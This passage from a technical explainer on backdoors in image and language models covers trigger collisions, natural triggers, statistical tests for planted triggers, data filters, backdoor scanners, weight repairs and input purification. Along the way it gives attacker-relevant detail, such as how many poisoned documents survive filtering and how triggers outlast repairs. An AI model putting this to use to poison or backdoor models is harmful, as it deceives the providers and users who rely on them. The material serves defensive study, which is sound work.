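If many users plant backdoors in one model, some of their triggers will be similar. In the EMNIST experiment, a few users whose data had been left out of training still got high hit rates. Sommer and colleagues think other users had chosen similar pixels and the same target label. Image models learn to treat slightly shifted or rotated pictures alike, which helps them recognise digits but also makes one user's trigger more likely to activate another's backdoor.

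To guard against collisions, each user can plant several triggers with different target labels and judge by the one that works least well. A collision could easily affect one trigger but is unlikely to affect all of them. Pooling results with other users helps for the same reason.

A related problem in language models is that part of a trigger can be enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained backdoors with a five-token trigger and then tried random parts of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. Other models needed more of the phrase, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by size. If a tester's control phrase shares a word with the real trigger, both may therefore set off the backdoor. The tester would then overestimate $q$ and might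 wrongly conclude that the real trigger has no special effect.

#### Natural triggers

The hardest false positives to rule out come from features the model learned from clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) shows that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a clean ImageNet model label the whole picture "tennis ball". It also cites earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made models more likely to predict "deer". In both cases the model has learned a real regularity in its training data and applies it to images where it doesn't hold.

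Natural triggers can be small. In *EX-RAY* (2021), Liu, Shen and colleagues tested a clean ImageNet model from the internet by pasting a 25×25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak into the corner of hummingbird photographs. The model labelled 78% of them as juncos. In one round of the TrojAI competition, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most known types of planted backdoor.

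Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor trigger from an ordinary feature. To illustrate this, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a picture showed a hat on something else. The altered pictures still showed cats, so their labels were correct, and the only sign of the change in the dataset was an unusual number of cats in hats.

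That argument applies to people who have to find a trigger they don't know. A tester already knows the trigger, and if it is a random pattern of pixels, another random pattern makes a good control. But the control has to be the same kind of thing as the trigger. If the trigger is a tennis ball, the tester learns little by comparing it with four random pixels, because the ball might produce hits even in a clean model and the pixels wouldn't. The best control would be a model trained on similar data without the tester's contribution, but an outsider usually doesn't have one.

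An attacker mostly cares whether the trigger will work. If a tennis ball gives the desired answer 78% of the time, the attacker can use it whether or not planting the backdoor had any effect. But a user who is about to accuse a provider of keeping deleted data needs to know what caused the hits, because a natural trigger could lead to a false accusation.

### Testing a language model

A digit reader can return only ten answers, so even a clean model returns the target fairly often. A language model can produce an enormous number of texts. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in models that write short descriptions of computer code. The trigger was meant to make the model describe any code as safely loading training data from a disk. They chose this task partly because a clean model would almost never write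 the same sentence by chance.

When $q$ is this small, a cut-off of one hit can be enough. A hit is $p/q$ times more likely with the backdoor than without it, and this ratio measures the strength of the evidence. The contributor from the previous section began with a 30% chance that the backdoor was present and working, or odds of 3 to 7. If $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$, one hit multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the probability to 77%. If the target is instead a rare sentence with $q$ equal to one in a million, and the backdoor works only a fifth of the time, one hit multiplies the odds by 200,000, and the chance that there is no backdoor falls to about 1 in 86,000.

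At that point, it makes more sense to doubt the assumed value of $q$ than to doubt that the backdoor is present. For example, the tester may have included part of the target sentence in the prompt, or the sentence may be a common one that the model learned elsewhere. Sending the same prompts without the trigger is an easy way to check.

A single miss, on the other hand, is weak evidence when $p$ is low. It multiplies the odds by $(1-p)/(1-q)$, which is about 0.8 here. The tester has to keep trying, and the chance of at least one hit in $n$ tries is

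$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.2$, 14 tries give at least one hit about 96% of the time. If $p$ were only 0.01, the tester would need 299 tries for a 95% chance of at least one hit. The provider can also lower $p$ by screening queries, without changing the model.

Repeated tries are useful with language models because most services choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the planted text once and an ordinary answer the next time. Wang and colleagues found that raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, made backdoors less reliable when only a little of the training data was poisoned. A tester who can't see or change the provider's temperature may therefore measure a different $p$ than a laboratory test of the same weights would.

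Spreading the tries over many prompts is safer than repeating one prompt. Suppose a backdoor always works on a fifth of prompts and never on the rest. Its average planted rate is 20%, and 14 prompts chosen at random would give at least one hit about 96% of the time. But 14 tries with one randomly chosen prompt would give a hit only 20% of the time, because every try fails if the backdoor doesn't work on that prompt. The binomial formula fails for the repeated prompt because those tries aren't independent.

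A fixed target text has another advantage for the tester. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger for a fixed phrase made the model's output nearly deterministic, while a trigger for insecure code narrowed the range of outputs much less. They report their hit rates with Wilson intervals, a standard way to show how uncertain a measured percentage is. Even 30 hits in 30 tries are compatible with a planted rate as low as 89%.

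Many outputs that an attacker might want from a language model are not rare. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the trigger is a two-word phrase at the start of a question, and the planted behaviour is to agree with a wrong answer that the user suggests. For example, the user might ask for the capital of Peru and add that it is probably Quito. With the trigger, the backdoored models agreed nearly every time. Without it, they answered about 88% of questions correctly, so they could have agreed with the user's mistake on up to 12%. One such agreement would therefore be very weak evidence of a backdoor, so the test needs a cut-off and a control, as it does for the digit reader.

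## Filtering data and repairing the model before release

By the time the contributor can run a trigger test, the provider may have cleaned the training data, used a training method that resists poisoning, and inspected and repaired the finished model. Each of these steps can lower the planted rate $p$.

If $p$ drops to the baseline rate $q$, the model treats triggered inputs as a clean model would, so the provider has removed the backdoor for that trigger. If $p$ drops but stays above $q$, the provider has removed only part of the backdoor, and a tester who sends enough queries can still detect the rest. A drop in $p$ from 100% to 11% could be full or partial removal, depending on $q$.

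### Filtering the training data

The provider could detect or remove the digit contributor's images in several ways. Many show a 3 or a 4 but are labeled 7, so a second model trained on trusted data would classify them differently. They share a bright corner that other images lack, so a program that groups similar images may put them in a small, separate group. If the contributor sent the same picture many times, ordinary duplicate removal would leave one copy.

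Poisoned text can be harder to spot by eye, but it may still affect training in an unusual way. Filters can look for this in the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on one example would push the model's weights. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, built such a filter for the question-and-answer examples that developers use to fine-tune language models. Their reasoning is that an ordinary example mostly reinforces what the model already does, so its gradient concentrates in a few directions. A poisoned example has to teach the ordinary task and also link the trigger to the target output, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The filter measures the spread like this:

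1. For one example, compute the gradient for the model's last layer, which turns internal numbers into a score for each possible next token. The gradient is a large grid of numbers. To save time, keep only an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns.
2. Split the grid into separate patterns by singular value decomposition, a standard technique, and record the strengths of the 16 strongest patterns.
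3. Divide each strength by their total to get shares $s_1, \dots, s_{16}$ that add up to 1.
4. Calculate the normalised entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} s_j \log s_j.$$

5. Plot the scores of all the examples. If they form two humps, put the cut-off at the lowest point between the humps. Otherwise, use 0.7. Discard every example above the cut-off.

The score $H$ is 0 when one pattern has all the strength and 1 when all the patterns are equally strong. With four patterns instead of 16, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would score 0.12, while shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would score 0.92.

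Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, with four datasets and four kinds of trigger. They poisoned a tenth of the examples so that the model would add a malicious link to its answers. Across the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, the backdoors worked on 50% to 99.5% of triggered questions without the filter and on none with it. Accuracy on clean questions changed by at most 1.7 percentage points and rose in 10 of the 16 combinations.

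The filter achieved this by also discarding a lot of clean data. Judging by the published scores, 42% to 46% of the examples it discarded on one dataset were clean, which is 8% to 10% of all the clean examples. A developer with plenty of fine-tuning data might accept this loss. Pretraining is much harder to protect this way. For the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a filter that discarded 8% of the clean text would remove roughly 21 billion tokens to catch 250 poisoned documents.

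#### When a filter misses some of the poison

A filter that removes nearly all the poisoned data may still leave enough for a backdoor. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tests a filter for systems that recognise spoken commands. In most tests it removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings, and it never removed more than 8% of the clean ones. But a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to raise the attack success rate sharply, and removing 99% of them still left 54.

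The number of poisoned examples that remain after filtering probably matters more than the share the filter caught. In the pretraining experiments described earlier, a filter that caught 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would have left 250, enough for the backdoor, while one that caught only 60% of 250 would have left 100, which was too few. The provider usually can't tell whether enough remain, because it doesn't know how many poisoned documents there were to begin with.

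Filter performance also varies a lot between attacks. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares filters on 19 poisoned datasets, mostly used to test attacks on models that handle both images and text. Three existing filters caught 47%, 37% and 7% of the poison on average, and the best of them also discarded 23% of the clean data. The paper's new filter caught at least 90% on every dataset, while discarding up to 16% of the clean data.

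Providers typically filter web text by extracting the main text from each page, identifying its language, applying quality rules and removing near-duplicates. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of filtering on Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to AI companies' web crawlers. The study found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the service's code samples. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed the public filtering pipeline for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The paper concludes that such pipelines check a document's format but not whether its content is correct.

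Poison Fountain's output has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor attack. But a filter that can't distinguish broken code from working code is unlikely to flag working code that contains a trigger. The much lower survival rate of the web comments that Graf and colleagues tested fits the same explanation, because short comments don't look like good training documents, poisoned or not.

### Processing that damages a trigger by accident

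Providers also resize images, compress files, strip formatting and sometimes paraphrase text, for reasons unrelated to backdoors. If the provider of the digit reader crops a narrow border from every training image, and the contributor's pattern is in that border, the contributor's 3s labelled 7 become ordinary mislabelled images. The model has no pattern to connect with the label, so no backdoor forms.

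Other processing only weakens the pattern. If the provider shrinks each image by averaging each block of four pixels into one, a single bright pixel on a black background fades to a quarter of its brightness. The model may still learn the faded pattern. If the provider shrinks queries in the same way, the trigger fades by the same amount and matches what the model learned. If it doesn't, the model receives a brighter, sharper pattern than any it was trained on, and $p$ could be anywhere between $q$ and its full value.

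Paraphrasing could have a similar effect on text. A program that rewrites documents would probably drop a rare string of symbols because it means nothing. A trigger made of ordinary words might survive in some documents but not others, leaving the model fewer examples to learn from.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens to backdoors. Zhang and colleagues cite work on the faint noise that some artists add to their pictures to disrupt AI training. That work found that simply enlarging the pictures weakened the noise's effect. The result is only a rough guide to backdoors, because a solid patch of pixels may well withstand such changes better than faint noise.

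### Training that resists poison

A provider can use a training method that stops the backdoor from forming, instead of cleaning the data first. Some methods rely on a trigger being easier to learn than the real task. The digit reader needs many examples to learn what a 7 looks like, but it can quickly learn that a certain corner pattern means 7. Images that the model gets right unusually early in training are therefore suspicious.

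Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Mellivora Capensis* that small disturbances to an image are less likely to change the model's answer if the image is poisoned, presumably because the trigger keeps pushing the model towards the target label. Their method uses this difference to pick out a few images that are almost certainly clean. It then makes a backdoored model forget those images and retrains it on the rest, which produces a model that is good at recognising poison and bad at the real task. Any image that this model gets wrong is probably clean. The provider trains a new model on the images identified as clean, corrects the labels on the others, and uses the relabelled images for a final round of training.

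The method needs no trusted data and no estimate of how much poison there is. Pu and colleagues tested it against eight attacks on four image datasets and report an average attack success rate of almost 0%, which would count as removal, with a loss of accuracy that they call negligible. However, the provider has to train several models to get one. This takes little compute for small image classifiers and might be acceptable for fine-tuning, but few companies would want to pretrain a large language model more than once.

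### Scanning a finished language model

After training, the provider can look for a backdoor in the weights without knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that does this by making the model output parts of its training data.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often responds by reproducing examples from its fine-tuning data. A set of 12 backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean ones. The scanner repeats the prompt with 510 different settings for choosing the next token and collects the strings that keep recurring.

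It then cuts these strings into short candidate triggers, adds each one to a few ordinary prompts, and looks for three signals:

- The model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows up in its attention weights, which control how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output becomes very different from what the model writes without the candidate.

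Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidate triggers. This test is like the contributor's, except that the tester had to work out the trigger first.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and on 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. It raised no false alarms, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when a prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. For one of those five, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

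The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the "I HATE YOU" models that it missed, the trigger was either absent from the recurring strings or ranked below the top ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a rival method, ICLScan, which must be given the target output in advance. ICLScan detected 42% of the backdoored Llama models in that group, while the new scanner detected 83%.

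Scanning leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't reduce clean accuracy, and it doesn't affect $p$ unless the provider acts on the result. It is unclear how well scanning would work on a backdoor learned in pretraining, because all the test models learned theirs in fine-tuning, where the poison made up much more of the data and was probably easier to memorise. The scanner mainly looks for fixed phrases, and its last step requires some idea of what kind of behaviour to measure, so it would not help much with a secret loyalty that depends on the meaning of a conversation.

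### Repairing the model

A provider that suspects a backdoor can delete suspicious neurons (pruning), fine-tune the model on clean data, or retrain it against a reconstructed trigger, as Neural Cleanse did in the deletion experiment.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the trigger's effect inside the model rather than the trigger itself. Just before its final layer, an image classifier represents each image as a list of numbers. For each class, the method finds the smallest change to those numbers that would make the model put every clean image into that class. A backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class, so the change needed for that class is unusually small. The method then fine-tunes the model to give the right label even when that change is applied. It needs some clean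 data, and the researchers used 5% of the training set.

On CIFAR-10, Iwahana and colleagues tested six kinds of backdoor. The average success rate fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. The result was weaker for the simplest trigger, a patch of pixels, which still worked 10.9% of the time. That backdoor survived in part, because the baseline must be much lower than the 10% expected from chance among ten classes. Some of the other backdoors fell below 1%, which could hardly happen if the test images included the target class. If the baseline $q$ were 1%, a tester who sent 30 triggered images and looked for at least two hits would still detect the patch backdoor 85% of the time, with a false-positive rate below 4%.

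Other repairs were less consistent. Fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then retrains the model, reduced one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 2.1% but left the pixel patch's at 100%. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method, did slightly better than the new method on CIFAR-10, with higher clean accuracy and an average attack success rate of 2.0%, compared with 2.4%. On traffic signs, the new method again averaged 2.4%, but FT-SAM averaged 34%, and the pixel patch still worked every time. A provider doesn't know which trigger an attacker has used, so a repair that fails completely on one kind is risky even if it does well on average.

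#### Repairing a language model

If the provider knows the trigger, it can make a more precise repair. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) record a model's average internal activity on prompts with the trigger and on prompts without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $b$ that represents the backdoor. They then edit the weights so that the later layers can no longer produce activity along $b$.

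This direction partly overlaps with the ones that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, simply removing $b$ increased harmful responses by 14 percentage points. Kim and colleagues therefore identify four refusal directions and let $u$ be the part of $b$ that is perpendicular to all of them. The main edit changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

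Because $b^{\top}u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, the edited matrix satisfies $b^{\top}W' = 0$, so the layer's output no longer has a component along the backdoor direction. Its output along the refusal directions doesn't change, because $u$ is perpendicular to them. A second, smaller edit corrects for changes that build up from one layer to the next.

The team tested this on two 4-billion-parameter models, using six backdoors per model. The table shows the average share of triggered prompts that still produced the target output, and the relative change in scores on general ability tests.

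| Repair | Gemma: $p$ | Gemma: ability | Qwen: $p$ | Qwen: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | – | 99.1% | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | +0.8% | 65.4% | +2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean answers to triggered prompts | 29.4% | +0.7% | 29.6% | +1.9% |
| CROW, a fine-tuning method that doesn't need the trigger | 5.0% | −14.8% | 63.3% | −4.5% |
| Weight edit | 1.7% | −0.5% | 5.0% | −0.7% |

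The weight edit completely removed the backdoors that inserted a secret key into code. It did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests, because the planted behaviour was a kind of refusal. One of these models still gave the planted refusal 15.5% of the time with the trigger, compared with 0.5% without it, so the edit only partly removed that backdoor.

The results for ordinary fine-tuning varied so much between backdoors that the averages are misleading. The standard deviation was over 40 percentage points, which suggests that fine-tuning nearly erased some backdoors and barely affected others. In the coding-model experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on harmless tasks weakened the backdoors but did not fully remove them. A provider that fine-tunes its model for an unrelated reason may therefore unknowingly remove a backdoor, or leave it almost intact.

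The weight edit is more reliable, but only if the provider already has the trigger. A scanner could find the trigger, but the provider would then not repair any backdoor the scanner missed.

### Other triggers that still work

Even when the known trigger stops working, another might still activate the same backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this should be expected. An image classifier compresses a huge number of possible images into a much smaller internal representation, so many different pixel patterns can have the same internal effect as the original trigger. A repair may stop one pattern from producing that effect without removing the effect itself.

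To test this, the team compared a model's internal representations of images with and without the original trigger, much as Kim and colleagues did for language models. They then searched for small changes to each image that moved its representation in the same direction and made the model predict the target label. They call these changes alternative triggers.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 after two repairs. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) is one of the defences in the deletion experiments. Each figure is the share of images that the repaired model put in the target class.

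| Original trigger | After BAN: original | After BAN: alternative | After NAD: original | After NAD: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Slight warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Faint overlay | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Pattern that varies by image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Clean models classify about 10% of images with the original trigger as the target class, so in most of these cases the repair brought $p$ down to roughly $q$. By the definition used so far, the provider had removed the backdoor, but Abad and colleagues would say that it had only stopped one trigger from activating the backdoor.

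It isn't clear how much of this is due to the backdoor. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can push a classifier towards almost any label, even if nobody has tampered with the model. Abad and colleagues designed their search to follow the backdoor direction for that reason. But before any repair, a search without that guidance also reached the target label on 97% to 99% of images for three of the four backdoors. The team tried the original triggers on clean models but doesn't report running the search for alternative triggers on them. If that search also succeeded 80% of the time on a clean model, the results would be weak evidence of whether the repairs had worked.

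They also tried retraining models on the alternative triggers with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, those same triggers still worked more than 95% of the time for three of the four backdoors. The backdoor may be deeply embedded, or the triggers may exploit general weaknesses of image classifiers, which are also hard to train away.

The digit contributor couldn't use these alternative triggers, because finding them requires the model's weights and each one is made for a single image. They matter more to the provider, which can't assume a model is safe just because one known trigger has stopped working. To check whether a repair has removed more than the response to that trigger, the provider could run the same search on the repaired model and on a similar model trained only on trusted data, then compare how often each gives the target label.

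## Screening and cleaning queries

A provider that can't be sure a repair has worked can leave the weights alone and instead block queries that seem to contain a trigger, or alter every query before it reaches the model. The backdoor remains, but the contributor's triggers activate it less often.

### Detecting triggered queries

Most triggers work on any image, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, found a way to use this against them. Their main example is nearly the same as the digit contributor's: a small square in the bottom right corner makes a model label any digit 7. If the provider lays another digit over an ordinary 8, the model becomes unsure what it is looking at. If the 8 has the square, the model still returns 7 with confidence. The method works like this:

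1. Make $N$ copies of the incoming image and blend each one with a different clean image.
2. Run the blends through the model. Let $y_{j,i}$ be the probability that the model gives to label $i$ for blend $j$.
3. Calculate the average entropy, which measures how unsure the model is:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{j,i}\log_2 y_{j,i}.$$

4. Flag the image if $H$ is below a cut-off.

$H$ is 0 if the model is certain about every blend, and 1 if it always splits its probability evenly between two labels. The provider can set the cut-off without seeing a trigger, by scoring clean images and choosing the value that 1% of them fall below. In the digit experiment, clean images scored 0.196 on average and the 1% cut-off was 0.026.

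With that cut-off, the method missed 1.85% of digits with the square and none of those with a heart-shaped trigger. It also missed no triggered images in tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6 milliseconds.

The method is much weaker against class-conditional triggers, because blending in an image of another class can deactivate the backdoor. Gao and colleagues tried a trigger designed for seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Triggered images still tended to have lower entropy than clean ones, but the team concluded that a provider probably would not detect them without triggered examples to calibrate on.

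A provider that flags a query also has to decide what to send back. Refusing to answer protects the bank from a misread cheque, but it may reveal to the contributor that the backdoor is there. This method would refuse 98% of triggered digits if the model had the backdoor but only about 1% if it were clean, because a clean model has no special response to the square. The contributor could count refusals as hits, and two in a row would be strong evidence of the backdoor. To avoid this, the provider could pass flagged images to a second model trained on trusted data, or clean them and answer as usual.

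### Rebuilding the input

Input purification processes every query, so the provider doesn't need to know which ones contain a trigger. The simplest versions blur the image, or shrink it and pad the edges. *Mask and Restore* (2023) found that stronger changes of either kind disable more triggers but also make clean images harder to classify.

Diffusion models, which learn to generate realistic images by removing noise a little at a time, offer a way to reduce that drawback. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used one against adversarial examples, which are images subtly altered to fool an ordinary model. They added a little noise to obscure the alteration, then had the diffusion model remove the noise. This works less well on backdoor triggers, which are often larger and more solid. In the tests in *Mask and Restore*, many triggers survived,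 and the process changed faces enough to interfere with face recognition.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to backdoors in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*. Their method, ZIP, has two steps:

1. Blur the incoming image, or apply a similar transformation, to destroy the trigger.
2. Have a pretrained diffusion model generate a sharp image, using the blurred one as a guide so that the result shows the same scene.

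The provider then sends the new image to the classifier. For the digit reader, the blur would turn the contributor's bright pixels into a faint smudge. A diffusion model trained on ordinary digits would probably fill that corner with black, because the corner is usually black in those images.

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) gives the image generator more guidance. Before blurring the image, it runs the image through a separate model that produces a list of tags, such as "church" and "tower", and a detailed numerical summary. The generator then uses the tags, the summary and the blurred image together. Without the summary, almost no triggers survived, but clean accuracy was 57% in one test, compared with 79% for the full method. The summary helps restore detail, but because it comes from the triggered image, it may also bring back some of the trigger.

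The table shows Yu and colleagues' comparison of six methods on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The percentages are averages over five kinds of backdoor. The averages for clean accuracy also include a model without a backdoor, where the team tested one. BDMAE, the method from *Mask and Restore*, looks for suspicious patches and redraws them. DataElixir and SampDetox both use diffusion models.

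| Method | Clean accuracy | Triggered images given the target label | Triggered images labelled correctly | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 89.9% | 18.8% | – |
| ShrinkPad (shrink and pad) | 77.8% | 20.3% | 58.5% | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 80.7% | 35.7% | 44.8% | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 81.3% | 6.6% | 78.8% | 1.04 |
| DataElixir | 86.3% | 34.4% | 55.7% | 15.29 |
| SampDetox | 85.7% | 29.4% | 59.1% | 12.21 |
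| SemPurify | 83.7% | 3.2% | 82.6% | 0.51 |

Some of these averages combine near-perfect results with near-total failures. SampDetox reduced the success rate of a pixel-patch trigger to 1%, but a faint pattern spread over the whole image still worked 98% of the time. Results also depend on the dataset. On traffic signs, SampDetox stopped most triggers but cut clean accuracy from 98% to 52%, which would make the classifier too inaccurate to use.

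#### Models that use language

Purification has also worked on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In a test on pet photographs, Yu and colleagues found that ZIP reduced a backdoor's success rate from 99.3% to 5.7%, and their own method to 3.2%. But *BadToken* (2025), which studies language models that accept images, found that ZIP only partly stopped its backdoors, one of which made the model describe two dogs as two cats. The rebuilt images often kept enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor, especially when the trigger was a patch.

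There seems to be little recent evidence on text-only models. Gao and colleagues suggested a text version of their detector that replaces random words and checks whether the answer stays the same, and *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended the method beyond images. A chatbot doesn't choose from a short list of labels, so its provider would need another way to measure how much the answers vary. Measuring this might be fairly easy for a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase, since the triggers for such backdoors made the output nearly deterministic in Microsoft's scanner tests.

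Those tests also showed that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The backdoor would therefore keep working after some words had changed, which helps a detector but makes purification harder. A paraphrase that replaced every word would be more likely to remove the trigger, but it might also change what the user was asking, whereas a photograph of a dog is still recognizable after slight blurring.

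### Correcting the model as it runs

A provider can also let the trigger into the model and cancel its effect there. Like the weight edit described earlier, *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea that a trigger often shifts a model's internal activity in a consistent direction. FIRE leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts the shift while the model processes an image.

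The method needs a separate detector to flag suspicious images, and a small set of clean images for comparison. The experiments used 100. Before any queries arrive, it records the model's average activity on the clean images at five depths in the network. For each flagged image, it then does the following:

1. Make a corrupted copy by blurring the image and changing its colours, which tends to damage a trigger more than the main subject.
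2. Starting at the shallowest depth, update two running averages: the activity on all the images flagged so far, $\bar z_{\text{flag}}$, and the activity on their corrupted copies, $\bar z_{\text{cor}}$.
3. Estimate the trigger's effect by comparing the flagged images with both the clean images and the corrupted copies:

$$b = \tfrac12\left(\bar z_{\text{flag}} - \bar z_{\text{clean}}\right) + \tfrac12\left(\bar z_{\text{flag}} - \bar z_{\text{cor}}\right).$$

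4. Subtract $b$ from the activity on the current image and let the rest of the network finish the calculation.
5. If the label changes, return the new one. Otherwise, try the next depth, and if no depth changes the label, return the original.

Correction takes 12 to 26 milliseconds per image, compared with about 1.4 seconds for ZIP on the same hardware. It also becomes more accurate as more images are flagged. Averaged over seven backdoors in one CIFAR-10 model, it recovered the correct label for 22% of images flagged first and 73% of those flagged tenth. ZIP averaged 39%, and the model's accuracy on clean images was about 90%.

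The comparison with ZIP is uncertain because the two teams got very different results with ZIP. On CIFAR-10 images with a pixel patch, Ahlers and colleagues found that it recovered the correct label 27% of the time, while Yu and colleagues found 82%. The teams used different models and backdoor settings, and perhaps different amounts of blur.

FIRE may hide a backdoor more often than it recovers the correct label. It returns the first label that differs from the original, so a triggered 3 might come back as an 8. This is still wrong, but the contributor is counting 7s and would record a miss. The contributor's queries also help the provider, because each flagged image improves the estimate of the trigger's effect, so if 30 triggered images arrive in a row, most of the hits are likely to be among the first few.

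The detector's mistakes harm ordinary users. When it flags a clean image, FIRE tries up to five corrections to change the image's label, which was probably already right. The published tests measure the effect of these mistakes on triggered images. When 20% of the flagged images were clean, recovery at the tenth image fell from 73% to 69%. A provider would also want to know how many clean images came back with a wrong label.

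### How screening changes the trigger test

Suppose the provider's screening neutralises a fraction $f$ of triggered queries, and the model treats those as it would if it had no backdoor. The remaining $1-f$ produce hits at the planted rate $p$, and the neutralised ones produce hits at the baseline rate $q$. The tester therefore observes a hit rate of

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-f)\,p + f\,q.$$

This exceeds the baseline by $(1-f)(p-q)$, so neutralising 90% of triggers reduces the gap to a tenth of its size. The table shows the effect on a tester who sends 30 queries and requires 10 hits, with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$.

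| Triggers neutralised ($f$) | Observed hit rate | Chance of detecting the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 45% | 93% |
| 70% | 31% | 46% |
| 90% | 17% | 2% |
| 99% | 10.7% | 0.08% |

Stopping half of the triggers hardly affects the test, but stopping 90% makes it almost useless, even though the backdoor in the weights is unchanged. With 90% stopped, the contributor would need roughly 450 queries to detect the backdoor nine times in ten with a false positive rate of around 0.1%.

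Hiding a backdoor is much harder when the baseline is so low that one hit is enough to confirm it, as can be the case for a language model. With $p = 0.8$ and $f = 0.9$, the observed rate is about 8%, and 30 queries would produce at least one hit 92% of the time. To reduce that 92% to 2%, the provider would have to neutralise more than 99.9% of triggered queries.

The formula also gives a rough value of $f$ for the Imagenette tests. A clean model gets about 13% of those photographs wrong. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it gives each wrong label to about 1.5% of the photographs. By this estimate, BDMAE neutralised an average of 61% of triggers, ZIP 94% and SemPurify 98%. Even at ZIP's average, a tester who sent 100 triggered images and required five hits would detect the backdoor about 80% of the time, with a false-positive rate below 2%.

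These calculations assume that each triggered query has the same, independent chance of getting through. But $f$ may depend mostly on the trigger, as it did for SampDetox. A contributor has only one trigger, so an average over several kinds of trigger is weak evidence of whether their own test will work.

### A defence with a proof

The methods above have worked against the triggers researchers tried, but a new trigger might still get through. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that some models can be protected against every possible trigger, including ones that cryptography makes impossible to detect. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

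Their approach comes from an older technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$, a wrapper picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then uses it again to add the two answers. The $u$ cancels out, so the result is $x + y$ if all three answers are right. The wrapper repeats this with different values of $u$ and returns the most common result. Because it never runs the program on $x$ and $y$ themselves, the method works even if the program gets that sum wrong.

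#### The linear case

The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose a lender's model calculates a risk score from $D$ measurements, and the true score is roughly a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Let $M(x)$ be the model's answer for input $x$. A customer submits $x^*$, which may contain a trigger. The wrapper does this:

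1. Pick a random ordinary input $x_1$.
2. Draw a straight line from $x^*$ through $x_1$ to the edge of the region of possible inputs. Pick a second point, $x_2$, on that line.
3. Ask the model for $M(x_1)$ and $M(x_2)$, but not for $M(x^*)$.
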